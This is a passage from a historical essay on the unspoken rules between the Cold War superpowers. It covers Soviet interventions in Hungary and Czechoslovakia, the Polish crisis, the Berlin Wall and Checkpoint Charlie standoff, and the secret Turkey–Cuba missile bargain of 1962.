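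Soviet leaders justified the invasion with what became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, after the party leader Leonid Brezhnev. It held that no country in the socialist community could abandon its obligations on its own, and that the community could use force to make its members meet them. *Word Politics* (1971), by Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband, argued that the Soviet Union had taken much of this language from Johnson's defence of the Dominican landing. Both leaders said that a regional community had a right to prevent political change in one of its members, and both presented a great power's decision as the community's own. Franck and Weisband thought this "echo phenomenon" made the Soviet invasion look less outrageous and also made it more likely.

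Franck and Weisband thought that what the United States had said and done in 1965 "estopped" its objections in 1968. In law, a court may hold that a person is estopped, or barred, from contradicting something he said earlier if others have relied on it. They acknowledged the case for Johnson's doctrine, which arguably kept communism out of the hemisphere and gave both superpowers firm boundaries. But they expected the American public to tire of enforcing such a doctrine long before Moscow did. They advised American leaders to listen to their own statements as if an enemy were making them.

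William Brisk (1972), in a review of *Word Politics*, agreed that a government's excuses affect what others expect of it, but he thought the book made too much of them. He argued that if the Dominican invasion made the United States look complicit in the Soviet one, the landing itself was mainly to blame, and more careful wording would not have changed that. He added that if aggression sets precedents, one could equally conclude that brinkmanship is the best policy.

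A 1956 conversation gives another reason for doubt. In a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* about a reception on 29 October, Bohlen told the State Department that Zhukov had defended the intervention in Hungary and asked what would happen in any other alliance in similar circumstances. Bohlen answered that NATO had no provision for using foreign troops in a member's internal affairs. Zhukov replied that the Warsaw Pact existed to protect socialist governments "from any threat". When Bohlen said he knew of nothing in its text to justify such an intervention, Zhukov answered that the pact "envisaged" it. Moscow thus had the core of the Brezhnev Doctrine nine years before Johnson sent troops to the Dominican Republic. Soviet leaders did not need Johnson's words to think of the argument, though his words probably made it harder for Americans to answer.

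### Acquiescence without consent

The political scientist Paul Keal tried to explain how such conduct becomes a rule. He treated spheres of influence as understandings that the superpowers inferred from each other's behaviour, both in "International Order and Spheres of Influence" (1983), a chapter of his book *Unspoken Rules and Superpower Dominance*, and in an article of the same year. According to Etzioni, Keal thought such spheres "unacceptable" by the ordinary norms of international relations but useful as a "device for limiting the danger of armed conflict between superpowers".

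Hungary fits this account well. During a visit to England in April 1956, Khrushchev warned that the Soviet Union would fight to keep its position in Central Europe, and British officials remembered the warning in October. When Moscow then used force, the Western powers protested but did not resist, which gave Soviet leaders more reason to expect the same response next time. Békés argues that the two sides had tacitly accepted the division of Europe since 1945, but that Moscow gained something closer to a firm guarantee from the Hungarian crisis. After 1956 it no longer had to consider Western reactions when it used force inside its bloc.

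That guarantee rested on acquiescence, letting a rival's act stand without accepting that it was right. Consent would have meant recognising a Soviet right to control Eastern Europe, and some British leaders were willing to go some way towards this. In May 1953 Prime Minister Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that he accepted the Soviet Union's right to a security zone in the region. Two years later his successor, Anthony Eden, prepared a plan for German reunification that would in effect have confirmed the existing division of the rest of Europe. According to Békés, the Americans could not imagine making such a concession even in principle, and West Germany vetoed the plan.

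A government that only acquiesces in a rival's sphere of influence keeps more options than one that consents to it. It can keep broadcasting to people in the sphere, complain at the United Nations and offer economic help to governments that loosen their ties to the rival. If it later thinks resistance would be safe, it can resist without breaking its word. The rival therefore has to guess how much the government will tolerate, so acquiescence is a less secure basis for a rule than consent.

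The people inside the sphere had not consented either. Zhukov told Bohlen that Soviet troops had entered Budapest because the Hungarian government had asked for help. Bohlen replied that a government that had to call in foreign troops plainly lacked the support of its people.

### Poland in 1980 and 1981

Poland was a harder test of this rule because Washington objected before any invasion. In 1980 Polish workers founded Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had millions of members and threatened the communist party's hold on the country. That December, with Soviet forces preparing near the border, President Jimmy Carter publicly warned that a military intervention would badly damage relations with the United States. Moscow did not invade, and a year later the Polish government itself imposed martial law and suppressed Solidarity.

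The conduct of both sides over Poland fits a narrow unspoken rule, under which neither superpower would send troops into the other's sphere but either could threaten political and economic penalties. Carter did not threaten to fight for Poland, though he did break the rule if it required Washington to treat Poland as Moscow's business. Békés classes the Polish crisis with those of 1956 and 1968 as only "apparent" conflicts between East and West, because none of them threatened the rival bloc's interests or challenged the division of Europe. He contrasts them with real crises such as the Korean War. His classification fits what the United States did with its army, but it makes Carter's open warning harder to explain.

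We also cannot tell how much the warning mattered. Soviet leaders had other reasons to hesitate, since their army was already fighting in Afghanistan and an invasion of Poland might have met serious resistance. Khrushchev had backed down in Warsaw in 1956 partly because he feared such resistance, without any comparable American warning. In 1981 the Polish government was also willing to suppress the opposition on its own.

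### Who paid for the rule

The moral objection to spheres is that people who had no say in the arrangement suffered so that the superpowers could avoid a war. Landa cites one count of 2,000 Hungarians killed, 17,000 wounded and 229 executed. Another source puts the executions as high as 600. Nearly 200,000 people fled a country of just under ten million.

American talk of liberation made this worse if it encouraged Hungarians to expect help. Géza Jeszenszky, who was fifteen at the time and later became Hungary's ambassador in Washington, said in an interview quoted by Thomas Torda that the administration's language had perhaps misled them, since "liberation was not meant seriously". The Los Angeles Times article *Hungary's 50-year grudge* quotes the writer Tamás Aczél, who fled in 1956, recalling that Hungarians had been naive to believe the slogans. Landa thinks that news of the UN's involvement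 in Hungary and the Middle East misled them more than American broadcasts did. He also reproduces a survey that asked 1,107 Hungarians why people had been willing to attempt an uprising. Forty per cent said the most important reason was Poland's example, and 11 per cent said encouragement from the West. The survey suggests that American slogans did not cause the revolt, but it does not show how many people kept fighting because they expected help.

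Etzioni accepts that the West failed to promote human rights and democracy in the Soviet sphere by leaving it alone. He defends spheres because they keep rival armies apart and make each side feel more secure. In his view, they reduce the risk of war as long as their boundaries are clear and they do not threaten either power's core interests. Keal thought that mutual respect for spheres had failed when the superpowers were drawn into the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Etzioni answers that the boundaries were unclear in both places, and notes that others have said the same of Korea. But his claim is hard to test unless we can tell beforehand which boundaries are clear, because people often take a war as a sign that the boundary was unclear.

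Other scholars doubt that a sphere has to harm the countries in it. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) point out that a liberal order developed within the American-led bloc during the Cold War. They also argue that the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, in which the United States warned European powers away from the Americas, helped protect newly independent states from recolonisation, though at the cost of American dominance. These examples show that spheres can differ greatly, but the Soviet sphere still harmed Hungarians in 1956.

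Etzioni says that the leading power in a true sphere of influence relies mainly on economic pressure and ideas, and that "sphere of dominance" may be a better name for an arrangement that depends on force. He argues that the United States should tolerate a Chinese sphere in Asia if Beijing builds it without coercion, a condition that would matter most for Taiwan. Yet much of his evidence that spheres prevent war comes from Eastern Europe, where Moscow kept control by sending tanks into Budapest and Prague. Those cases are weak evidence that a sphere without coercion would hold together, or that a great power would refrain from force when a country tried to leave.

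## Berlin and the Wall, 1958–1963

Western governments could leave Hungary and Czechoslovakia to Moscow by doing nothing. Berlin was harder because they already had soldiers there. The victors of 1945 had divided the German capital into four sectors. The American, British and French sectors made up West Berlin, which lay 110 miles inside East Germany. The Soviet Union could block the roads, railways and air corridors between the city and West Germany, while West Berlin gave East Germans a way to leave their country.

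Moscow blocked the land routes to Berlin in 1948, and the Western powers supplied the city by air until the blockade ended the next year. General Lucius Clay, who governed the American zone of Germany, first called for a military response but then settled on the airlift, according to Ingo Trauschweizer's *Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie* (2006). Soviet forces shot down none of the transport aircraft, and the Western armies never tried to force a convoy through. This set an early limit. One side could obstruct the other's traffic and the other could find a way round, but neither would start a battle over it.

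### The refugees

East Germany sealed its border with West Germany in 1952, which left Berlin as "the last loophole to the West", in the words of the online collection *German History in Documents and Images*. About half a million people crossed between the city's eastern and western sectors every day. According to the Berlin city government's *Construction of the Berlin Wall*, around 2.7 million people left East Germany for good between 1949 and 1961, and about half of them were under 25.

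A table in the same collection, *Refugees from the GDR to the Federal Republic of Germany*, gives the yearly numbers. They peaked at 331,000 in 1953, when Soviet troops put down a workers' uprising, and fell to 144,000 in 1959 before rising to 199,000 in 1960 and 207,000 in 1961. In July 1961 more than 1,100 people a day arrived in the West, and on 9 August more than 1,600 registered at the Marienfelde reception centre in West Berlin. Chronik der Mauer's *Chronicle 1961* reports that the daily average there doubled between June and the first three weeks of July.

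Soviet threats had made the problem worse. According to the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Wall, Fifty Years Ago* (2011), the CIA's Berlin station thought people were leaving because they feared a Soviet treaty with East Germany would end their "last chance to escape". American officials in the city expected the departures to ruin the East German economy. Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, told Khrushchev on 1 August that the country's shops had been without potatoes for two months and that he could not fix the economy while the border stayed open.

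### From the ultimatum to Kennedy's speech

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to settle the status of Berlin. If they refused, he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and let it control the routes into West Berlin. The Western governments did not recognise East Germany, and they based their right to be in the city on their victory over Hitler. If East German officials ran the checkpoints, Western convoys would have to accept their authority or force their way through.

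The United States rejected the demand, the deadline passed without a treaty, and the dispute continued through 1960. Trauschweizer doubts that Khrushchev meant to carry out his threat, since an exposed West Berlin gave him a constant way to pressure the West. But Khrushchev repeated the ultimatum when he met the new American president, John F. Kennedy, in Vienna in June 1961. Kennedy left visibly shaken, and his advisers thought Khrushchev would probably provoke a crisis that autumn or winter to force the Western garrisons out.

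Kennedy answered on television on 25 July. In his *Report on the Berlin Crisis* (1961) he asked Congress for another $3.25 billion for the armed forces and for an increase in the army from 875,000 to about one million. He said he wanted "a wider choice than humiliation or all-out nuclear action". He also said the United States would fight for its presence in West Berlin, its access to the city across East Germany, and the freedom of the more than two million people who lived there.

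Kennedy did not promise in the speech to keep the border inside the city open. He called West Berlin "an escape hatch for refugees", but only in a list of roles he ranked below its importance as a test of Western will. He also gave up no legal claim, since he still described Berlin as under Allied control and separate from East Germany. He announced a limit without negotiating it, much like Schelling's parachutist who names a meeting place before the jump, and Soviet leaders could work out what lay outside that limit.

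### What Moscow could have known

Senator J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was more explicit. On 30 July he suggested on television that closing the escape route could be negotiated. He said that "the Russians have the power to close it in any case", and that the East Germans had a right to close their borders. His remarks caused a furor in West Germany. Willy Brandt, the mayor of West Berlin, at first could not believe that Fulbright had made them.

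American diplomats had privately reached much the same view. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, cabled on 24 July that both Washington and the West Germans thought it better in the long run for potential refugees to stay in East Germany. He advised against giving the impression that Washington would take strong countermeasures if the East Germans "closed the hatch". On 9 August, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told American ambassadors in Paris that they had to separate vital interests from those that were important but not worth risking war. The vital ones were the Western presence in West Berlin and physical access to it. The National Security Archive notes that the refugees did not come up at this long meeting.

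Khrushchev had formed a similar impression. The Wilson Center's *Notes on the Conversation of Comrade N.S. Khrushchev with Comrade W. Ulbricht* (1961) records him telling Ulbricht at a planning session on 1 August that if they closed the border, "the Americans and West Germans will be satisfied". He cited Thompson's remark that the exodus was causing problems for the West Germans. This is unusually direct evidence of tacit bargaining, because a leader predicted from a rival's hints that the rival would accept something it could not openly approve.

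But the historian Hope Harrison, whose research the National Security Archive cites, found that Khrushchev had secretly approved Ulbricht's request in early July. Kennedy's speech and Fulbright's remark came later, so they cannot explain the original decision. They could only have made Khrushchev more confident that the plan was safe.

The two leaders also had to decide where to close the border. The Soviet ambassador in East Berlin wanted to control the outer edge of the whole city, which would have respected the four powers' claim to govern Berlin together. Khrushchev objected that refugees who reached West Berlin would then be stuck there, in a huge camp that West Berliners would show to tourists. He preferred a barrier inside the city, and Ulbricht, who had long argued that the border ran through Berlin, agreed. They chose the boundary of the Soviet sector. Because that line was already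 on the map, the Western powers had little reason to wonder whether East German police would keep advancing.

### The border closes

In the early hours of Sunday 13 August 1961, East German police and soldiers sealed the boundary between East and West Berlin. According to the History of Government blog's *When the Wall Went Up* (2021), Brigadier L. F. Richards of the British military police drove to the Brandenburg Gate and saw them blocking it with concrete and barbed wire. Soviet troops took up positions around the city but left sealing the boundary to the East Germans.

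Harrison points out in the Wilson Center's *East Germans Pressured Soviets to Build the Berlin Wall* that the builders kept the barrier on East Berlin soil and started with barbed wire. They brought in concrete only when it was clear that the West would not resist. This caution suggests that Moscow was less certain of the American reaction than Khrushchev had sounded on 1 August.

Rusk condemned the closure the same day. In his *Statement by Secretary of State Rusk concerning Travel Restrictions in Berlin* (1961), he blamed the exodus on "the failures of communism in East Germany" and accused the authorities of denying people a free choice. But he added that the measures were not aimed at the Allied position in West Berlin or access to it. At a meeting a few days later, he called the closure a "non-shooting" issue and speculated that it might make a settlement easier. Kennedy reportedly said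 "a wall is a hell of a lot better than a war".

The Western commandants in Berlin waited until 15 August to protest to their Soviet counterpart. Their delay alarmed West Berliners, and American diplomats warned of a crisis of confidence. Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson to the city. He also sent 1,500 soldiers, who drove across East Germany and arrived on 20 August. The generals Kennedy consulted saw little military use in sending them, and General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander, thought Berlin was indefensible with or without them. But the convoy tested the route that Kennedy had promised to defend, and Soviet forces let it through.

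Moscow did not touch the Western garrisons or their access to the city, and Washington did not try to reopen the border. Moscow's restraint is the better evidence of a rule, because Moscow gave up more. According to *Endangered Berlin*, Ulbricht wanted the Soviet army to take West Berlin, and Norstad's opinion suggests it could have. Taking the city would have ended East Germany's refugee problem and humiliated the United States. The United States would have gained much less by tearing down the wire. Its officials preferred the refugees to stay at home and feared that a revolt in East Germany could spread into a wider war.

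### Tanks at Checkpoint Charlie

The settlement left open whether Western officials could keep driving into East Berlin without showing their papers to East German guards. They had always done so, but no written agreement clearly gave them this right. In September Kennedy sent Clay, then a retired general, back to Berlin as his special representative. Clay believed that the Soviets did not want a war and would restrain Ulbricht only if the situation became dangerous enough. Without telling his superiors, he had a copy of the Wall built so that American soldiers could practise tearing it down. Soviet intelligence found out, and the commander of the US Army in Europe shut the project down when he heard of it.

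On the evening of 22 October, East German guards at the Friedrichstrasse crossing, which the Americans called Checkpoint Charlie, stopped the senior American diplomat Allan Lightner on his way to the opera with his wife. He refused to show his papers. According to the Berlin Wall Foundation's *Theater of the Cold War*, he crossed nearly two hours later with eight armed military policemen, returned, and repeated the crossing until the guards no longer stopped him. A Soviet officer admitted that the East Germans had exceeded their authority, but over the next few days the guards turned back more Americans. On 25 October ten American tanks drove up to the checkpoint.

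The week before, Kennedy had agreed that if the East Germans barred the crossing, two or three tanks could demolish the obstacle and then withdraw at once into West Berlin. Clay wanted to go further, and on 26 October he asked Rusk about a raid deep into East Berlin, "tearing down parts of the Wall as we return". Rusk refused, because entry to East Berlin was not a vital interest. The National Security Archive concludes that the Soviets mistook the American tanks for an attempt to break through the Wall. If so, they misread Kennedy's intentions, though they had good reason to suspect that Clay wanted to break through.

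On the evening of 27 October ten Soviet tanks faced ten American ones, less than a hundred yards apart. In an article for the Atlantic Council, its president Fred Kempe writes that Khrushchev had ordered the Soviet crews to hide their national markings and wear plain black uniforms. As with the Soviet pilots in Korea, the disguise would have let both governments pretend their forces were not confronting each other. But hundreds of spectators and journalists were watching, and Clay told a press conference that the tanks proved that the Soviets ruled East Berlin.

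That night Clay learned that twenty more Soviet tanks were coming, which would bring the total to thirty, the same number the Americans had in the city. He told Kennedy on the telephone that this showed the Soviets did not intend to do anything. His reasoning was plausible, since an army planning to attack would probably have brought more tanks than the defenders had. But a nervous gunner could still have opened fire, which is what worried an American tank commander at the checkpoint.

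Kennedy ended the standoff through a back channel, a private contact outside ordinary diplomacy. His brother Robert, the attorney general, met Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, and the two sides agreed that the Soviet tanks would leave first. They pulled back at about 10:30 the next morning, some sixteen hours into the standoff, and the American tanks followed half an hour later. Because the agreement was unwritten, each government could tell itself that it had not given way.

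Kempe and Trauschweizer disagree about who came out ahead. Kempe sees an American retreat, because the United States stopped sending armed escorts with its civilians. He also quotes a message in which Rusk reminded Clay that Washington had "acquiesced in the building of the wall" and so had gone a long way towards accepting that Moscow could isolate East Berlin. Trauschweizer thinks Clay achieved his main aim, because he forced the Soviets to show publicly that they, not Ulbricht, controlled the border. Both descriptions fit what happened next, when the Americans stopped contesting the identity checks and began to demand papers from Soviet officials in return.

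A smaller dispute that began in February 1962 ended in a similar way. The Soviets announced that they were temporarily closing the air corridors to Berlin for military exercises. Clay wanted fighters to escort civilian aircraft, but Kennedy's advisers did not support him. The two sides eventually agreed that the corridors would stay open above 10,000 feet and that nobody would fly lower.

### Ulbricht's part

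In *Moscow Stonewalled Until 1961* (2004) and her book *Driving the Soviets Up the Wall*, Harrison argues that Ulbricht pressed for the border closure against Soviet reluctance, which suggests that the two superpowers did not settle Berlin by themselves. Ulbricht had considerable leverage for the leader of a weak state. Khrushchev could not let East Germany collapse, so every refugee who left strengthened Ulbricht's case. Harrison adds that Khrushchev also hoped the Wall would show the Chinese that he could stand up to the West.

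The transcript of 1 August only partly supports her. Ulbricht brought the crisis to Moscow and had already had the barbed wire delivered. But Khrushchev described the "iron ring" around Berlin as his own idea, offered Soviet troops to set it up, corrected Ulbricht's plan for announcing it, and scolded him for depending on West German trade. By August he was acting as a partner in the plan, even if Ulbricht had pushed him into it.

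Her evidence on what followed matters more for the question of rules. In September 1961 Khrushchev warned Ulbricht by letter against steps that could worsen the situation in Berlin. A year later his deputy Anastas Mikoyan assured the British politician Harold Wilson that Moscow was keeping "a tight hold on Ulbricht". The limit in Berlin depended on each power's control over people who wanted to go further, and Kennedy had a similar problem with Clay. Trauschweizer is still unsure whether the East German guards were following Soviet orders in October 1961.

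### A settlement over Germany

In *A Constructed Peace* (1999), the historian Marc Trachtenberg asks why the two powers came so close to war over Germany if both could live with the division of Europe. He argues that the real danger was West German power, above all the prospect that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, and that Moscow put pressure on Berlin because the West was vulnerable there. In his account, a wider settlement had taken shape by 1963, under which West Germany would stay non-nuclear, American troops would remain to protect it, and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

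No single document contained this bargain. Part of it appeared in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which West Germany signed and which allowed only underground tests. Khrushchev had also connected the issues. The American journalist Walter Lippmann reported that when he asked why a German treaty was so urgent, Khrushchev said he wanted the borders and the status of Berlin fixed "before Hitler's generals in West Germany get the atom bomb". In August 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, saw a possible deal in which the United States would accept the border between Poland and East Germany in return for guarantees for West Berlin. The State Department's *January–June 1963* shows that Rusk and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, were discussing nuclear non-proliferation as well as Berlin early that year.

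This account has two difficulties. The first is that Khrushchev and Ulbricht spent most of their planning session on food, steel and refugees, which fits Harrison's explanation better than Trachtenberg's. This is less damaging than it looks, because Khrushchev could have wanted both a closed border to save East Germany and a treaty to contain West Germany, though the Wall achieved only the first aim.

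The date is a more serious problem. According to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had already promised in 1954 not to develop nuclear weapons on West German soil, as a condition of joining NATO. That promise did not rule out sharing control of American weapons, and a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews dominated the West German debate throughout the early 1960s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not address the issue directly until 1968. In 1963 both powers could probably see where West Germany's nuclear status was heading, but they could not yet be sure of it.

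### Did the Wall lead to Cuba?

Critics of Kennedy's restraint think it encouraged a more dangerous gamble. Kempe describes the Soviet attempt to install nuclear missiles in Cuba a year later as an aftershock of Berlin. On this reading, Khrushchev had watched Kennedy protest against the Wall and then accept it, and expected him to do the same over the missiles. Clay had given a similar warning in late 1961, writing that the free world seemed ready "to concede more and to resent less as Soviet pressure increases".

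One argument against this reading is that Kennedy kept what he had said he would defend, namely the garrisons, the access routes and West Berlin's freedom. Khrushchev never signed the separate treaty he had threatened since 1958. If he had concluded that Kennedy would not fight for anything, West Berlin would have been the easiest place to act on that belief, because Soviet forces surrounded it. Yet he left it alone, even after the tanks withdrew. He also had reasons for sending missiles to Cuba that were unrelated to the Wall.

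This reply shows that Khrushchev believed Kennedy about Berlin, but not what he expected Kennedy to do elsewhere. Kennedy had defined his interests in Berlin very precisely. When Khrushchev decided in the spring of 1962 to send the missiles, Kennedy had not yet given a comparable warning about Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy's acquiescence in the Wall may therefore have mattered less than the lack of a clear warning about Cuba.

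### Writing it down

Ten years after the closure, on 3 September 1971, the four powers reached a formal agreement on Berlin. President Richard Nixon reasoned that reunifying the city "was not feasible", but he could not accept a West Berlin cut off from West Germany and without Western protection (Nixon Foundation, 2014). The Soviet Union promised unimpeded civilian traffic between West Germany and West Berlin. In return, the Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not a constituent part of West Germany, although ties between the two could develop.

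Much of this put existing practice into writing. The garrisons and the Wall stayed. The four governments still disagreed about Berlin's legal status, so they worded the text to let each keep its position. The Soviet promise on civilian traffic went further than past practice, because Moscow had previously treated such traffic as East Germany's business. Once Moscow accepted responsibility for it, East Germany could less easily start another crisis by stopping cars on the road to Berlin.

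The agreement did not make it safe to cross the Wall. ZZF Potsdam's *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989* counts at least 140 people who died there. Of these, 101 were trying to escape, 31 were not, and eight were East German border guards. Earlier counts ranged from 78 to more than 200, partly because researchers used different definitions and partly because the East German secret police hid deaths where they could. An earlier report from the same project, Hertle and Nooke's *The Victims at the Berlin Wall, 1961-1989* (2011), breaks down the 138 deaths then confirmed by year, with 103 by the end of 1971 and 35 afterwards. More than 600 people died trying to escape along the whole border between the two German states, including the Wall, according to the city government's *Victims of the Wall*.

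## The Cuban missile crisis and the rules that followed it

In October 1962, fourteen months after East Germany closed the border in Berlin, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The crisis probably brought the two governments closer to nuclear war than anything else in the Cold War, yet it is hard to say which rule Khrushchev had broken.

### Missiles in Cuba and missiles in Turkey

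The United States already had medium-range nuclear missiles, called Jupiters, in Turkey, next to the Soviet Union. Khrushchev called them "analogous" to his own in Cuba, and Cuba had as much legal right as Turkey to accept an ally's weapons. If there was a general rule against putting missiles near a rival's territory, the United States had broken it first. The historian Barton Bernstein argues in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy was partly responsible for installing the Jupiters.

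American officials objected to Khrushchev's secrecy and deception. NATO's council had formally approved the Turkish bases, so Moscow could protest before the missiles arrived. Khrushchev shipped his missiles to Cuba in secret while Soviet officials denied it. In his *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), Robert Kennedy described telling Ambassador Dobrynin on 23 October that "the duplicity of the Russians" had been a major reason for the American response. About six weeks earlier, Dobrynin had assured him that there were no long-range missiles in Cuba and never would be. Dobrynin interrupted to confirm that he had said so, but Moscow had not told him the truth either.

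Secrecy had helped to contain the air war over Korea because Washington could overlook the Soviet pilots. But Khrushchev planned to hide the missiles in Cuba only until they were ready, then announce them when Kennedy would find them much harder to remove. The secrecy therefore looked like an attempt to deny Washington any chance to object.

Cuba's location also mattered. It is about ninety miles from Florida, in a region that the United States had long treated as its own sphere, and Americans were not used to being within range of missiles in a neighbouring country. The United States thought Moscow should accept that sphere, but Moscow had already rejected it by arming Cuba. Kennedy warned publicly in September that he would not tolerate offensive missiles there, but they were already on their way.

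### Bargaining in October

On 16 October Kennedy learned that a U-2 reconnaissance plane had photographed missile sites in Cuba. He and his advisers debated in secret for six days whether to bomb the sites, invade the island or blockade it. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein (2025) points out in *The Missiles of 1962* that the hawks and doves among them never reached an agreement that Kennedy could have acted on, and that he also worked behind their backs.

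On 22 October, Kennedy announced the discovery on television, along with a "quarantine" to stop ships from taking offensive weapons to Cuba. He avoided the word "blockade" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. He also threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any attack on the United States or Latin America.

The quarantine was the sort of limit Schelling had in mind. Stopping ships differs in kind from bombing a base, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether there would be a clash. Soviet ships approached the line and changed course. But the quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, where Soviet crews were hurrying to finish the bases. Meanwhile, more than 100,000 American combat troops were gathering in Florida for a possible invasion.

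Khrushchev wrote privately to Kennedy on 26 October. He suggested that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island or support an invasion. He did not quite offer to withdraw the missiles. In a message broadcast the next day, he explicitly offered to remove them, but also asked the United States to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Under this proposal, each side would pledge not to invade the other's ally.

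Kennedy's reply, excerpted in the State Department's records, listed what he took to be "the key elements" of the private letter, beginning with the removal of the weapons under United Nations supervision. In return, he would lift the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion. He did not mention Turkey. By treating a hint as a firm offer, Kennedy gave Khrushchev something definite to accept.

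### The promise about Turkey

That evening, 27 October, Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin alone at the Justice Department, and each man wrote an account. In Dobrynin's *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), the ambassador asks about the missiles in Turkey, and Kennedy replies that the president sees no insurmountable difficulty if they are the only obstacle to a settlement. Kennedy says the Americans would need four or five months to withdraw them and could say nothing about it publicly. He adds that only two or three people in Washington besides himself and his brother know of the offer.

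The American account is much less generous. In his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could be "no quid pro quo" and that any decision belonged to NATO. He also wrote that he was sure these matters could be resolved if four or five months went by, but somebody crossed that sentence out by hand.

Dobrynin's version is more convincing on this point. The crossed-out sentence contains the same timetable, and Robert Kennedy had a reason to leave it out of the American files. On 30 October, the date of Kennedy's memorandum, Dobrynin reported in a *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) that Kennedy had just confirmed an "understanding" about the Turkish bases, provided that nobody connected it with Cuba. Bernstein calls the offer a "hedged promise", which allows for the differences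 between the two accounts.

The Americans also refused to put the promise in writing. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy an unsigned letter from Khrushchev that described their conversation. Kennedy wrote in the Office of the Attorney General's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) that he thought the letter did not properly describe what he had said. He returned it the next day and, according to a summary of Dobrynin's report, said he preferred to handle the Turkey issue orally. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, close to the promised date.

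Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that secrecy was necessary because the alliance had decided together to put the missiles in Turkey, and announcing that the president was withdrawing them on his own would "tear apart NATO". According to the National Security Archive, the allies would have seen it as "a concession to blackmail". They might then have wondered which of their own defences Washington would trade away in the next crisis. The president also had congressional elections to face in November.

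### What the secrecy taught

Within hours of Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles, Kennedy telephoned the former presidents Eisenhower, Truman and Hoover and misled them. According to History News Network, he described Khrushchev's public demand about Turkey and told Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal". This fitted the story his brother and other advisers later told, in which Kennedy had cleverly answered Khrushchev's private letter and ignored the public one. They called this the "Trollope Ploy", after a Trollope heroine who chooses to treat a small gesture as a marriage proposal.

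The secret lasted for decades, so people could reasonably conclude that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had given in. Rusk famously said that the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and the other fellow had blinked. The actual settlement suggests that an American president in a later crisis should threaten his rival but also offer something that makes retreat bearable, rather than refuse to bargain and wait, as Rusk's version would imply.

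Scholars still use the older account. Duck of Minerva's *On the Legitimating Effects of Brinksmanship* (2022) criticises the political scientist Matthew Kroenig for using it to support his claim that nuclear superiority gives a decisive advantage in a crisis, when many historians find the account of a trade more credible. American superiority may still have influenced Khrushchev, but a crisis that ended in a trade is weak evidence that superiority alone was decisive.

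Secrecy also made the settlement look more one-sided than it was. Khrushchev had won a promise on Turkey but could not use it to defend himself in public. China's communist government accused him of surrender, and his colleagues removed him from power two years later, though they had many other complaints.

### Three incidents on 27 October

While the leaders were bargaining on 27 October, people far below them made decisions that could have started a war. Soviet officers in Cuba, acting without Moscow's approval, ordered an anti-aircraft crew to shoot down a U-2, and its pilot was killed. Washington did not know this, and Robert Kennedy spoke to Dobrynin that evening as if the Cubans had fired. He warned that American planes would shoot back if fired on again and that this could set off a chain reaction. President Kennedy held off retaliating.

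Another U-2, on a flight to the North Pole to collect air samples, strayed over the Soviet Far East. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. The U-2 got home, but Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviets could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber.

The third incident involved B-59, one of four Soviet submarines bound for Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo that the Americans did not know about. American ships found B-59 and dropped small explosive charges to signal that it should surface. The US Navy had drawn up this procedure on 24 October, and the State Department had sent it to the Soviet foreign ministry. But the submarine commanders later said they never received it, according to a 2012 collection from the National Security Archive. A signal cannot work as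 a convention if only one side recognises it, and the charges may have sounded like an attack to the men inside B-59.

Accounts of what followed differ. Vadim Orlov, the officer in charge of radio intercepts on B-59, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's recollection, printed in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all," but then calmed down, consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

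Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, told the National Security Archive in 2012 that the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, American planes and searchlights convinced Savitsky that war had begun, and Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway from the conning tower. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer.

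These accounts are hard to reconcile, and no witness is ideal. Ketov was not on board. Of the others whose stories the Archive compares, only Arkhipov saw the exchange on the tower. In his only public account, from 1997, Arkhipov described low-flying planes that fired more than 300 shells around the submarine. But he presented a nuclear launch only as something Savitsky might have done, and did not mention his own part in stopping Savitsky. The report that the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident.

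It is also unclear whether Savitsky could have fired the torpedo on his own authority. The magazine Peace News says he needed the consent of the two other senior officers. The Archive's 2012 collection describes spoken instructions to the captains to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed their hulls. Savitsky probably called for the torpedo, but we don't know how close the crew came to firing it.

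### Risk-taking or luck

Schelling saw a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks. A government can't plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately, because the war would destroy it too. But it can take steps that might lead to war by accident, and the rival may retreat to reduce that danger. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the core of brinkmanship.

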